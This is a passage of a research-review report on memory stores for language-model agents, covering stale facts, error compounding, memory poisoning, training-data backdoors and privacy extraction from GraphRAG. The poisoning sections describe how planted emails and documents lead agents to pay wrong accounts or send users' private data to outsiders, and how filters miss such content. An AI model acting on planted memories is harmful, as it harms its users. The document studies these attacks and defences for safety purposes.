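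Tether's results depend on capturing the links. When the conversation stated a dependency in one session and the check came in another, the agent published a larger share of unsafe items, between 9.4% and 22.1%. It published 1 of the 370 unsafe items whose chain of links was complete, but 40 of the 81 with a missing link. Tether also does not account for alternative support. At the hospital, it would mark the warning about A and B as unsettled even if the clinical report was sound, and someone would have to recheck the warning.

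If nobody recorded the links, a system can try to infer them. *TRACE* (2026) uses one step to propose memories that new evidence might invalidate and another to examine each proposal. For example, a change of destination can invalidate a travel plan, but a later conversation about trains does not. Language models perform both steps, so they can miss dependencies. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) warns that wrong judgements about dependencies cause missed and unnecessary revisions.

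### What versions and rollback can restore

Rollback means returning a store to an earlier version. It works well for a faulty merge that someone notices the same day, but not for the retraction. The curator entered study 1's finding on 10 January, so returning to the 9 January version would also remove entry 2, which is still sound, and everything else the hospital had added since. To remove only what depends on study 1, the hospital needs links between entries as well as old copies.

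Many systems therefore keep every entry and mark the ones that no longer hold. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses four labels: active, needs verification, historical only and superseded. If a hotel sells out, for instance, PACMI keeps the old note that rooms were available but marks it superseded, and marks a recommendation based on it as needing verification. In the paper's comparison, PACMI answered all the questions about the past correctly, while a system that rewrites old memories in place answered 42% of them correctly.

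The researchers found less evidence that following the links improves answers. Without that step, PACMI made 11 errors on 300 questions instead of 3, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Each case had only six earlier memories, and the model could see five entries at a time, so those entries usually included the new evidence anyway. The researchers also supplied the links by hand.

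Restoring an earlier value can cause new errors. In *MoM* (2026), withdrawing a value makes the previous one current again. This is right if the withdrawn value was a typing mistake. But suppose entry 1 had replaced an older claim that drug A has no effect on enzyme E. Withdrawing entry 1 would bring that claim back, even if the hospital had other reasons to doubt it.

Changing the store cannot undo what people or agents have already done. *MemTX* (2026) follows the recorded links from a withdrawn belief, revokes dependent beliefs and sets dependent summaries aside for rebuilding. If an agent has acted on the belief, the system calls for a compensating action where one is possible and otherwise logs the effect as irreversible. A company may be unable to recover a refund it has sent, and a hospital cannot take back a drug that a patient has swallowed, though the log can show the hospital which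 patients to contact. The repair will miss a decision if the agent never recorded that it relied on the belief.

Keeping old versions also conflicts with erasing private information. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, which never alters an old version and uses movable tags to show which one is current. An auditor can follow the history, but so can anyone who gains access. If a patient asks the hospital to erase a diagnosis, removing the tag hides the diagnosis from ordinary searches but leaves the text in place. Redacting the old versions, as Anthropic's memory stores allow, would remove the text but also part of the history that an auditor might need.

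## How do systems with external stores go wrong without an attacker?

The fictional hospital learned that study 1 was unsound because a journal retracted it. Most errors in a store are not announced this way. Suppose the hospital has a language model write entries from medical reports, and one report states, "Drug F may raise levels of drug B in patients with kidney disease." An ordinary mistake can corrupt this fact at any step between the report and the answer a doctor receives.

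### Writing the entry

The model could start by reversing the relation and writing that drug B raises levels of drug F. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) examines 6,014 triples that a language model extracted during 100 research tasks and finds 2.4% of them faulty. In 1.48% of the triples, the source was related but did not directly state the relation. Another 0.65% had no basis in the source, and 0.27% distorted its direction or meaning. One triple reversed cause and effect by stating that media misrepresentation worsened legal barriers for transgender people.

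Conversations are harder, because a system also has to decide what to keep. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested memory systems on long conversations containing about 15,000 facts that they should store. Memobase stored 15% of them, Mem0 43% and MemOS 74%. In each of the five systems whose entries the researchers could inspect, less than 62% of what the system stored was accurate. MemOS comes from a company that employs some of the researchers, so its lead deserves some caution. A newer model trained for this job stored 96.6% of the facts in the same test, according to *MemReader* (2026).

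An auditor can check a false triple against its source, but a missing fact leaves no entry to check. The gap may not show in an agent's work either, since agents tested by Ma and colleagues completed nearly every task even without a memory.

### One thing or two?

A system that overwrites old facts has to recognise when a new statement is about a fact it already holds. If one report refers to drug F and another uses its brand name, the system has to know that both names mean the same drug. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) measured the effect of failing to make such matches, using real facts that had changed over time, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for.

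Exact name matching worked almost perfectly when every statement used the full name. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", it split 89.3% of facts across several entries, and the first search result was up to date for only 16.9% of questions, down from 97.2%. A matcher with a list of alternative names split only 6.6% of facts. Edge and colleagues' version of GraphRAG matches names exactly, so it is vulnerable to the same problem.

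The opposite mistake is attaching a fact to the wrong entity. *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses* (2025) describes extracted links that pointed to a different entity named in the same text. If that entity was not yet in the graph, the mistake created a stray node, which a reviewer might notice. If it was already there, the false link joined a legitimate node and looked like any other link. A system can also overwrite a correct fact after confusing it with another, but it can recover the fact if it keeps superseded entries.

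### Dropping the conditions

The triple (drug F, raises, drug B) leaves out "may" and "in patients with kidney disease". It could also omit that the claim comes from a single report.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested whether memory systems preserve the standing of a claim. They put each of 350 claims into two versions of a conversation, one in which the user stated the claim and one in which it came from elsewhere, such as an assistant's suggestion the user never accepted. Seven language models then wrote memories of these conversations under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from systems such as Mem0 and Graphiti.

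On average, 17.8% of the claims that users had not endorsed were stored with more authority than their source allowed, for example as a user's own decision. This happened in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the other stored none of these claims. The systems kept only 26.0% of the unendorsed claims, so about two-thirds of those they kept had gained authority. When the researchers required the models to keep the claims, 55.8% gained authority, but this fell to 9.9% when the models also had to preserve the source and any uncertainty.

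The form of an entry also affects whether its uncertainty survives compression. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 uncertain claims in two ways, with the uncertainty either in a labelled field or in brackets after the claim. A model then compressed each claim along with other notes into very little space. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the uncertainty survived in 30.3% of cases with the field and 14.4% with the brackets. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the bracketed remark longer did not help. This favours structured stores, although compression this heavy often removed the uncertainty even when it was in a labelled field.

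### Entries that go out of date

Suppose a larger trial later finds that drug F has no effect on drug B. If the system adds the new finding but keeps the old one, both match a doctor's question about F and B. In Murshed's test, embedding search ranked an outdated statement first for 53.0% of questions. The question "Which team does Peter Sagan currently play for?" is about equally similar to the statements about his old and new teams.

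Putting the newer of the two best matches first raised the share of up-to-date first results from 46.4% to 92.5%. But the old statement stayed in the results, and one of the two models that read them became less accurate. In another comparison, two methods returned the same first statement for all 468 questions and differed only in the later results. When the results had no dates, this difference changed the two models' accuracy by 29.5 and 65.6 points, so a developer who checks only the first result would miss the problem.

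Systems with external stores often fail to record that a fact has changed. The six that Chen and colleagues tested missed between 37% and 94% of updates, often because they had not stored the original fact. The extractor in *MemReader* missed only 5.1%. *STALE* (2026), which tested 400 scenarios, found that a system can recognise an entry as outdated and still not act on the new fact. Models did badly when a request presupposed the old fact, and when one change made other memories invalid.

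### Looking up, fetching and reading

A correct, current entry helps only if the model looks it up, retrieves it and uses it correctly. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 answers from their web-trained Co-LMLM to questions about little-known subjects, and 55 were right. In 32 of the 45 wrong answers, the model retrieved the wrong entry. In 12 it never looked up the fact in question, and in one it retrieved the right entry but did not state the answer.

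When asked who directed a film called *The Photo*, the model searched at the right moment but retrieved the name of a cinematographer, then described a photographic magazine. When asked who wrote the screenplay for *Mary's Ankle*, it looked up the film's year, genre and director, but not the writer. Some of the 32 wrong entries were not really search failures. For instance, at least five books are called *Rage*, and the model named the author of a different book from the one used in the test. In other cases, the store may not have contained the answer.

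Forcing the model to search before answering raised scores by up to 9.3 points, with a smaller version of the model rising from 40.5% to 49.8% on sentence completion. The web-trained model gained between 2.7 and 6.4 points. But a forced search can bring in a wrong fact when the model would otherwise have answered correctly. Across all 1,399 questions about little-known subjects, forcing a search corrected 101 answers and made 63 correct ones wrong.

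Co-LMLM rarely misuses an entry, partly because its entries are short phrases that it has learned to copy. Longer evidence is easier to misread. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested models that were given only the relevant evidence from long conversations. On one benchmark, a small Qwen model still got 26.6% of questions wrong, and GPT-5.6 Luna got 7.2%.

They also compared 11 memory systems with a plain search of the original conversations, using three benchmarks and three language models. The plain search, with two rounds of retrieval, scored higher in 90 of 99 comparisons. Lost facts explain only part of the gap. When the researchers traced a sample of facts into the stores, they found that Memory-R2 kept 72.6% of them intact and MemoryOS kept 98.4%. Yet MemoryOS scored 7.6 to 10 points below plain search on the benchmark with the most direct questions. He and colleagues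 found that memory systems often split evidence across entries, mixed it with unrelated material or reworded it so that it no longer resembled the question. However, their benchmarks favour plain search, and the memory systems answered some questions that it missed.

### How errors multiply

The fact about drug F has to survive seven steps: extraction, matching names, keeping the conditions, updating, deciding to search, fetching and reading. If each step works with probability $p$ and errors are independent, a chain of $k$ steps works with probability

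$$P = p^k.$$

If an answer depends on seven steps that each work 95% of the time, it is right about 70% of the time. For 95% of answers to be right, each step must work about 99.3% of the time. The same formula applies to an answer that combines several entries. The middle row below uses the accuracy of the triples in *A Tale of Two Graphs*.

| Chance that each link is right | 2 links | 5 links | 10 links |
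|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.0% | 95.1% | 90.4% |
| 97.6% | 95.3% | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| 90% | 81.0% | 59.0% | 34.9% |

Errors are often not independent. If a program confuses drug F with drug G, every link that passes through F may be wrong. Suppose two links are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. If they always fail together, those figures rise to 90% and 10%. A chain that needs both links is then right more often than it would be with independent errors, but a curator who treats the two entries as confirming each other is ten times as likely to be misled.

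One error can also cause the next, which makes a chain do worse than the formula predicts. For example, a system that fails to store a fact can't apply a later update to it. Repairing errors makes a chain do better than predicted. The system in *A Tale of Two Graphs* revises its graph as it works, and only 7 of the 6,014 triples were both faulty and used to direct a search before the system corrected them.

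### Summaries of summaries

Each time an agent condenses its notes, it adds another step at which facts can be lost. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model read a long document containing 12 facts and periodically replaced its notes with a summary. At the end it recalled 33% to 56% of the facts, and it did worst when it summarised most often. When it could still search the original text, it recalled about 95%.

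Some kinds of information survive repeated compression better than others. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), each round of compression cut a conversation to about a sixth of its length. After three rounds, the model retained 62.0% of general knowledge but only 36.3% of corrections to how it worked. Training the same material into the weights preserved more of both, with 94.3% of the general knowledge and 74.6% of the corrections retained.

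Rewriting can also make notes harmful. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles it had already solved without notes. The model wrote general lessons from the correct solutions to these puzzles, updating its notes after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions together, it still solved every puzzle. Both versions used the same solutions, so the piecemeal rewriting must have caused the drop.

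Zhang and colleagues found that the model grouped together puzzles that worked differently and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. They suggest that early mistakes also shaped later rewrites, which would make errors depend on each other in another way. Stronger models had the problem too. An agent using GPT-5.5, with full control of its notes, improved from 78% to 80% on similar puzzles, then fell to 68%. In several other tests, keeping the original records worked about as well as using the lessons, but those records grow without limit.

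A rewrite can also turn a passing remark into a lasting fact. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) had a user mention in conversation that Alice had become an administrator. Alice later lost the role, but the memory system never saw the conversation that mentioned this. Mem0 and LangMem both stored her promotion as a plain fact in all four test conversations. An agent using these memories wrongly approved 69% of access requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the correction came up in the same conversation as the promotion, both systems recorded it and the agent approved no requests. The test was small, with 16 requests for each system.

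### The same failures without a store

A network that answers from its weights alone avoids bad entries and failed searches, but it invents facts, recalls rare facts poorly and has no information about events after its training. *Beyond Questions* (2026) collected statements from 20 models and compared them with reference facts. Of the statements that the references did not support, 11.5% contradicted them, with rates from 3.1% for GPT-5 Nano to 25.3% for Llama 4 Scout. Many of the others may be true but missing from the references.

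A model with an external store can still make up facts, because it writes the text around each lookup itself. A checker could confirm only about a third of the statements in biographies written by the largest LMLM that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch.

Stores help most with rare facts. Feldman and colleagues tested two sizes of SmolLM2, an ordinary open model. On general quiz questions, the version with 1.7 billion weights scored 45.1% and the version with 360 million scored 25.4%. On little-known subjects, they scored 24.0% and 22.7%, while Co-LMLM, which has about 360 million weights and a store, scored 50.6%.

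Murshed found that the two models correctly answered 8.8% and 24.4% of questions about changing facts without a store. With one, accuracy ranged from 32.7% to 98.5%, depending on how the system handled old entries. The comparison may understate the models' accuracy without a store, because the test treats the facts of 2020 as current and a model may have learned more recent ones.

### Visible errors and persuasive ones

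A store makes some of these errors much easier to find. A log shows that Co-LMLM answered a question about a film with an entry about a cinematographer, or that it never searched for the screenwriter. A query can find two entries that name different teams for Peter Sagan. A network that gives a wrong answer from its weights leaves no similar record to check.

An entry that has lost the conditions under which it holds is harder to catch because it looks like a correct one. The triple (drug F, raises, drug B) has the right form and cites a real report, so a doctor has more reason to believe it than an unsupported answer from a chatbot.

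Language models respond to this kind of confidence too. Kwon gave five models a note that made the same false claim in different wordings. When the note stated flatly that Alice was an administrator, every model wrongly approved 81% of requests. When it said she was "probably" one, the rate was between 0% and 40%. Attributing the flat claim to a user made little difference to four of the models. Omitting "may" from the triple about drug F could therefore matter more than omitting its source.

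Warnings added afterwards did not work well. Some models ignored an "unverified" label, and an instruction to distrust the memory made all five models refer every request to someone else, even when the memory was correct. A second source worked better, and three models decided all 30 test requests correctly when they had a staff directory to check. But the directory was always right and independent of the memory. A summary that the hospital's own system wrote from the entry about drug F would not be an independent check, because it would repeat the entry's mistake.

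## How can outsiders corrupt or extract what a store holds?

A false entry about drug F can get into the fictional hospital's store through a misread report, or someone could plant it there on purpose. Poisoning means putting false or harmful content into a store, or into a model's training data, so that it affects later behaviour. Outsiders may also want to extract private entries by getting a system to reveal them in its answers.

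### One write, many later readings

An attacker rarely needs direct access to the store, because anything that influences what the system writes there can also influence how it acts later. Ma and colleagues describe agent memory as a store in which each version depends on the previous version and on new evidence. One piece of false evidence from an email, a web page, a shared document or a message from another agent can therefore persist through every later version.

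*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contrasts memory poisoning with prompt injection, in which text that a model is reading contains instructions for it. Prompt injection requires that text to be in the model's input every time, whereas memory poisoning needs only one successful write, after which the agent treats the content as its own knowledge.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested simulated office assistants with five memory designs and four language models. The attacker could only send emails and calendar invitations. The assistants stored the planted content in about 98% of attempts, and in about 60% they later acted on it when the user made an ordinary request.

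How often planted content affects an agent depends heavily on how freely the agent uses its memory. Dash and colleagues compared two agent programs running the same language model. HERMES saves information readily and loads its saved memory into every session, while OpenClaw saves less and searches its memory only when the agent chooses to. Planted content reached HERMES's memory in 66.7% of attempts and OpenClaw's in 34.3%. Averaged across attack types, about 43% of attempts on HERMES and 5% on OpenClaw affected a later session. The two programs differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that saving and loading information freely, which makes an agent's memory useful, also makes the agent easier to attack.

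An attack can look like an ordinary mistake. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document describing a temporary payment procedure. If the agent stores the procedure without its end date, it may pay the wrong account weeks later. In the paper's tests of 24 combinations of agent, memory and model, malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and caused the intended harm in 50.3%.

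### Does a graph resist poisoning?

Turning documents into a graph gives some protection. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three systems against an attack that plants a wrong answer to one question and was designed for plain text retrieval. On cyber-security questions, it succeeded 97.4% of the time against plain retrieval, 68.4% against GraphRAG and 63.2% against LightRAG. On medical questions the rates were closer, at 69.5%, 58.9% and 56.8%.

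Liang and colleagues suggest several reasons. The model that builds the graph may leave out part of the planted text, and when it reads a false statement next to a true one, it tends to keep the true one. Retrieval also favours nodes with many links, and a newly planted node has few. *KEPo* (2026) likewise finds that older attacks do badly on GraphRAG, but warns that this does not make the system robust.

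The drawback is that one false relation can affect many answers. In the hospital's store, every warning about taking drug B with a drug that inhibits enzyme E depends on entry 2, (enzyme E, breaks down, drug B). If someone replaced that relation with a false one, the system could give wrong answers about taking drug B with drug A, drug C or any other drug that inhibits E. When Liang and colleagues attacked relations that many questions share, they reached success rates of up to 98% with less planted text than the older attack needed.

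An attacker who can edit a trusted source may be able to corrupt the store by changing a few words, without adding anything. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, changed 60 words in a collection of 134,072, less than 0.05% of the text, and GraphRAG's accuracy fell from 95% to 50%. After the edits, the program no longer linked different passages about the same thing, so single nodes split into several and chains of facts broke. Murshed's tests had shown that ordinary short names can cause the same fault. In a second experiment, aimed at particular questions, changing 48 words out of 94,496 produced the attacker's answer 93.1% of the time. The altered text read naturally, and existing detection methods missed the changes.

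These edits work by misleading the program that extracts a graph from text. Curators who enter each triple by hand would probably still recognise that two passages describe the same drug, but a false statement in a study could mislead them too.

A graph can be harder to corrupt than text. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) compared attacks on text and on graph relations in a store of UK building guidance, with the same number of planted passages for each question. The text attack replaced a correct value, such as the width of an escape stair, in 33 of 150 answers, and the graph attack did so in 22. The difference was smaller among questions that shared an entity with another question (11 against 9, out of 60). This fits Liang and colleagues' explanation, but the numbers are too small to confirm it.

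He's thesis also found that people could not have recognised the poisoned answers by their tone. Poisoning lowered accuracy by 21.6 percentage points but the share of strongly assertive answers by only 4.3.

### Harm that no single entry contains

Many defences inspect each entry before the system stores it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on a benchmark of 1,227 hand-checked cases, each combining an ordinary history, some planted content and a later task. It used ten language models with three kinds of store: chunks of undivided text, lists of facts, and notes arranged in levels with summaries.

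Without planted content, the models completed about 94% of the tasks correctly. With planted content and no defence, they behaved as the attacker intended in 54.7% to 66.9% of cases. GPT-4o had the lowest rate and the newer GPT-5 the highest, so the more capable model was not safer. Stores of text chunks were the most vulnerable and fact lists the least, apparently because splitting the planted content into facts diluted it. None of the three stores was a knowledge graph.

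In some cases one harmful entry was enough to cause harm, while others required several entries together or a particular situation to trigger it. The table shows the attack's success rate under some of the defences, averaged over the models.

| Defence | One harmful entry | Several entries together | Only in a later situation | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
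| Check each new entry for consistency | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Have a language model judge each new entry | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Rank retrieved entries by the reliability of their source | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

The consistency check prevented about 90% of the harm from single entries but only 56% of the harm from combinations. The language-model judge prevented 73% of the harm from single entries and 57% from combinations. It also stopped 75% of the attacks set to trigger in a later situation, so it was weakest against combinations. Ranking by source did little against single entries, but it worked better against combinations than either of these checks, which run when entries are written, because a combination fails if the search misses one of its parts.

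Entries 1 and 2 in the hospital's store together imply an interaction between drugs A and B, though neither entry mentions it. False entries can imply a false conclusion in the same way, and checking them one at a time will not reveal it.

Gao and colleagues measure this effect by extending the removal test for one entry to pairs. Let $r$ be the model's answer when it reads all the retrieved entries, $r_{-i}$ its answer without entry $i$, and $r_{-ij}$ its answer without entries $i$ and $j$. If $d$ measures how different two answers are, the influence of one entry and the interaction of a pair are

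$$\Delta_i = d(r, r_{-i}), \qquad \Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - d(r, r_{-ij}).$$

Suppose the model gives a harmful answer, and $d$ is 1 if a removal restores the right answer and 0 if it does not.

| How entries $i$ and $j$ cause the harm | $\Delta_i$ | $\Delta_j$ | Effect of removing both | $\Omega_{ij}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
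| Only $i$ matters | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The interaction is positive when the entries depend on each other and negative when each can substitute for the other, as when two copies of a fact mask each other's influence. In the benchmark's combination cases, the average interaction was 0.176, and removing all the planted parts corrected 88.9% of the harmful answers.

The researchers knew which entries they had planted. An auditor without that knowledge has far more to inspect, because a store of 10,000 entries contains about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. The planted entries may also arrive weeks apart, so the system may check one before the others exist.

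Checking at reading time is more manageable, since ten retrieved entries form only 45 pairs. But a positive interaction is not by itself a sign of poisoning, because entries 1 and 2 also have one whenever a model combines them correctly. Drawing conclusions from several facts is a main reason to build a structured store. The auditor still has to judge whether the conclusion is true.

### Judging content and judging sources

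Filters for prompt injection protect memory less well than developers often hope, because a plausible false fact may contain nothing for a filter to detect. Dash and colleagues tested four such filters. The best detected 84.4% of planted content that contained explicit signs of manipulation, but only 42.5% of content that looked like ordinary information. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a filter that caught 83% of injected instructions in one test but blocked none of 360 poisoned memories.

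The alternative is to judge an entry by its provenance. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that attackers can manipulate trust scores that are based on content, partly because a confident tone raises the score. It caps an entry's trust at the lower of its content and provenance scores, so good wording cannot make up for a doubtful source. *Forget to Improve* (2026) tested one type of injection attack on a small memory system running on the user's own device. It reports that the attack succeeded about 80% of the time without a provenance score and never with one.

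*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured the drawbacks of such a defence. Six current models acted as an office assistant over 60 simulated sessions, receiving details such as suppliers' bank accounts from users and outside documents. Without a defence, planted items caused a wrong action in 2% of cases with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 93% with Llama 4 Maverick. Most of the difference arose when the models selected what to save, as Llama saved every planted document.

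Motwani then labelled each memory as trusted or untrusted and showed the labels to the models. With the labels, four models almost never acted wrongly, but GPT-6.1 Terra still did in 15% of cases and Llama in 67%. When the surrounding program enforced the labels, no attack succeeded against five of the models. Against Llama, 5% of attacks succeeded, each time because the simulated user approved a bad request. When that user approved half of the bad requests, the rate rose to 15%.

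Enforcement lowered accuracy even when nobody was attacking. A real supplier may also email a new account number, and the assistant had to confirm it with the user. With each of the six models, the assistant got 86% of requests right on its own, 3 to 14 percentage points lower than with no defence. Showing labels without enforcing them lowered accuracy by up to 30 points for some models. In that version, the system could merge a user's statement with an outside one, and the merged entry then counted as untrusted and expired.

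A thesis by He shows why a low rate of successful attacks can be misleading. A filter that admitted only text from an approved list of documents cut successful attacks from 15.7% to 2.3% with no measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary questions, though another version of the filter lost 32 points. Systems that checked each answer against the text it cited also had few successful attacks, but they refused 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, and their accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 58 to 74 points.

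The approved list does not help if an approved document is wrong. It also did not cover the descriptions a language model had written for the graph, because these had no record of their sources. A provenance rule therefore has to also cover derived entries, whose sources are the hardest to record.

Torres and colleagues checked memories both when they were written and when they were retrieved. In the strictest write check, one language model scored each new memory on seven points, including its source and potential for harm, and a second model reviewed the result. Together with a screen on retrieved memories, this check reduced the attack success rate to below 12% on three of the four models and to 20% on the fourth, a small Llama model. The assistants' ability to recall facts and use tools generally changed little, although some memory designs lost more with the small Llama model.

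Neither Torres and colleagues nor Motwani tested attackers who adapt to the defence. Motwani notes that such attackers have repeatedly broken defences against prompt injection that had seemed nearly perfect, so a determined attacker would probably achieve higher success rates than these.

### Repairing a poisoned store

If an attack gets through, someone has to find the entries responsible. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, present a tool for this, which shares its name with Ma and colleagues' benchmark. It starts from a harmful action that someone has noticed. The tool replays the event without each retrieved memory in turn and records how much the harm decreases. It also scores how strongly each memory contradicts similar ones. If $C_i$ and $A_i$ are these two scores for memory $i$, put on a common scale, the tool ranks memories by

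$$D_i = \alpha C_i + (1 - \alpha) A_i$$

and removes those at the top. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and GPT-4o as the agent, successful attacks fell from 70% to 0% on a question-answering task and from 83.3% to 0% on a shopping task. Deleting the same number of memories at random did not help.

The result is sensitive to $\alpha$. On the question-answering task, 34% of attacks still succeeded when $\alpha$ was 0.4, and 29% when it was 0.8. The reported value of $\alpha$ was the best of four that Tan and colleagues tried on the same tasks, so it may suit those tasks better than others.

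The tool also failed when the poisoning was dense. In the question-answering task, it removed every successful attack when a fifth of the memories were poisoned, but 60% of attacks succeeded when a quarter were poisoned, and 90% when half were. Removing one false memory does little when others support the same answer (a negative pairwise interaction). The false memories also agree with each other, so they no longer stand out as contradictions. Tan and colleagues suggest rolling back the whole store at that point.

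A repair should also preserve harmless memories. Chen and colleagues gave agents a general request to correct their poisoned memories, without naming the false content. In 56.1% of cases, the agents both removed or neutralised the false content and kept every required harmless memory.

### Poisoned training data

A network without a store can be poisoned through its training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They planted documents that gave the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain input. The number of documents needed stayed nearly constant, although the largest model was trained on about 43 times as much text as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker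 must control a certain percentage of the data, which would have made large models harder to poison. It is less certain that the result holds for commercial models, which can have many more than 13 billion weights.

Size does not protect a store either, because a search retrieves the entries that match a question, however many others there are. In He's experiment, planting one passage was enough to get it cited in every targeted answer. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* cites an attack that succeeded at least 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned.

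An attacker has to poison training data before the model trains on it, and everyone who uses the model is then exposed. If a store accepts new entries, an attacker can poison it at any time, but the damage is limited to the people and agents who use that store.

The cause of a harmful action is usually easier to find with a store than with a network alone. An investigator can look up which entries the system retrieved before the action and replay the event without them. With a network, the best place to look may be the training data. In Anthropic's auditing tests, searching that data exposed planted content far more reliably than inspecting the model did, so developers have a reason to keep a searchable copy of it.

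Damage is also easier to undo in a store than in a network's weights. A curator can delete a false entry and rebuild what depended on it, if someone recorded the dependencies. A developer can retrain the network without the bad documents, which is expensive, or train it to forget them, which often leaves the information in the weights. Proposals to train an agent's core model regularly on its own memories therefore call for caution, because poison that an investigator could have found and deleted in the store would pass into the weights.

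### Getting private entries out

Someone who can only ask a system questions can sometimes extract far more from its store than the owner intended. In *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025) built stores from two sets of 5,000 documents, Enron emails and conversations between doctors and patients. They sent each system 250 questions designed to draw out stored content and counted how many of the retrieved entities, such as names and illnesses, appeared in the answers.

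Targeted questions extracted 7% to 24% of the retrieved entities from plain text retrieval, and 26% to 74% from GraphRAG and LightRAG. With the emails, plain retrieval leaked about 50 personal details such as phone numbers, LightRAG leaked 156 to 184, and GraphRAG leaked 542 to 727. With the medical conversations, however, around 200 extractions succeeded against each system.

Part of the gap comes from the test, because the questions asked for entities and relations, which a graph system already has in its prompt. Liu and colleagues' counts do not support their other conclusion, that graphs leak less of the original documents. In the targeted test, plain retrieval repeated no long passages word for word, while LightRAG repeated up to 298 passages from the source text. After 250 questions, GraphRAG had revealed more than 27% of all entities in the medical graph.

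Simple defences did not stop the leakage. Instructing the model to protect sensitive information made little difference. Retrieving only entries very similar to the question reduced leakage, but a strict similarity threshold left the system with almost no entries. Summarising the entries first reduced leakage from general questions but sometimes increased it for questions targeting a particular detail.

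All of these defences leave the private entries within the system's reach and try to limit what comes out. With access rights for each user, the program would search only the entries that user may read, so the model would never receive the others and could not repeat them. Ordinary weights cannot be filtered by user in this way. Liu and colleagues did not test access rights, so their study does not measure the benefits or drawbacks.

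Derived entries make access rights harder to apply. A safe rule is that a person may read a derived entry $e$ only if they may read everything it came from:

$$\mathrm{readers}(e) = \bigcap_{s \,\in\, \mathrm{sources}(e)} \mathrm{readers}(s).$$

If a hospital uses GraphRAG to write one report from fifty patients' records, only someone with access to all fifty may read it. The hospital could build a separate graph for each group of staff, but it would pay for the extraction and the reports for every graph. It could also let more people read the report after a reviewer has checked that it doesn't identify anyone.

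Access rights would not stop a poisoned agent from misusing entries its user is allowed to read. Some of the content Torres and colleagues planted led assistants to send their users' private information to outsiders. To prevent that, the hospital would also need to restrict where an agent can send what it has read.

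## Would people be able to read a store built for machines?

An attacker who plants a false triple in the fictional hospital's store has to put it in words, so a curator who finds it can at least read it. But the words are there for people. A neural network converts them to numbers before using them, so a store built mainly for machines could keep only the numbers.

### Graphs with vectors in place of words

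K. Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a store of this kind in a long technical report, *QNRs* (2021). QNRs are quasilinguistic neural representations, which work somewhat like language but consist of a network's own numbers. In a two-page summary, *Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021), Drexler describes replacing words with embeddings and syntax with graphs.

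The table shows three ways in which the hospital could record one finding about drug A.

| Form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sentence | "At high doses, drug A probably slows enzyme E." |
| Triple | (drug A, inhibits, enzyme E) |
| QNR | [this inhibition] → agent → [drug A]; → target → [enzyme E]; → condition → [range of doses]; → support → [strength of the evidence] |

Each bracket in the last row stands for a list of numbers, and the links can carry lists of numbers too. The English labels are only for readers of the table and would not be in the store.

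An entry is a graph with a vector $x_v \in \mathbb{R}^d$ for each node $v$ and a vector $r_e \in \mathbb{R}^k$ for each link $e$. A triple is an entry with two nodes and one link, where every vector comes from a fixed list of names. Entries in general can hold much more. For comparison, a vector of about a hundred numbers can describe a face well enough to pick it out of a crowd, which is very hard to do in words. Similarly, the node for "this inhibition" could record how strong the effect is, how it grows with the dose and which other effects it resembles, all of which the triple leaves out.

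Vectors can stand for words and graphs can represent syntax, so Drexler infers that QNRs can express everything natural language can, and more. If an entry holds content that no sentence can express, anyone reading it in English translation must miss some of that content.

Developers could build such a store by training one network to turn sentences into graphs and another to turn the graphs back into sentences. Training would reward the pair for preserving the meaning, and auditors could use the second network as a translator. Programs could then combine entries by a loose form of unification. In logic, unification matches two expressions and fills the gaps in each from the other, so (drug A, inhibits, ?) and (?, inhibits, enzyme E) yield (drug A, inhibits, enzyme E). With vectors, the parts only have to be compatible. If one entry describes a dose as high and another narrows it to a certain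 range, combining them produces a derived entry that has the narrower description and that nobody has written as a sentence.

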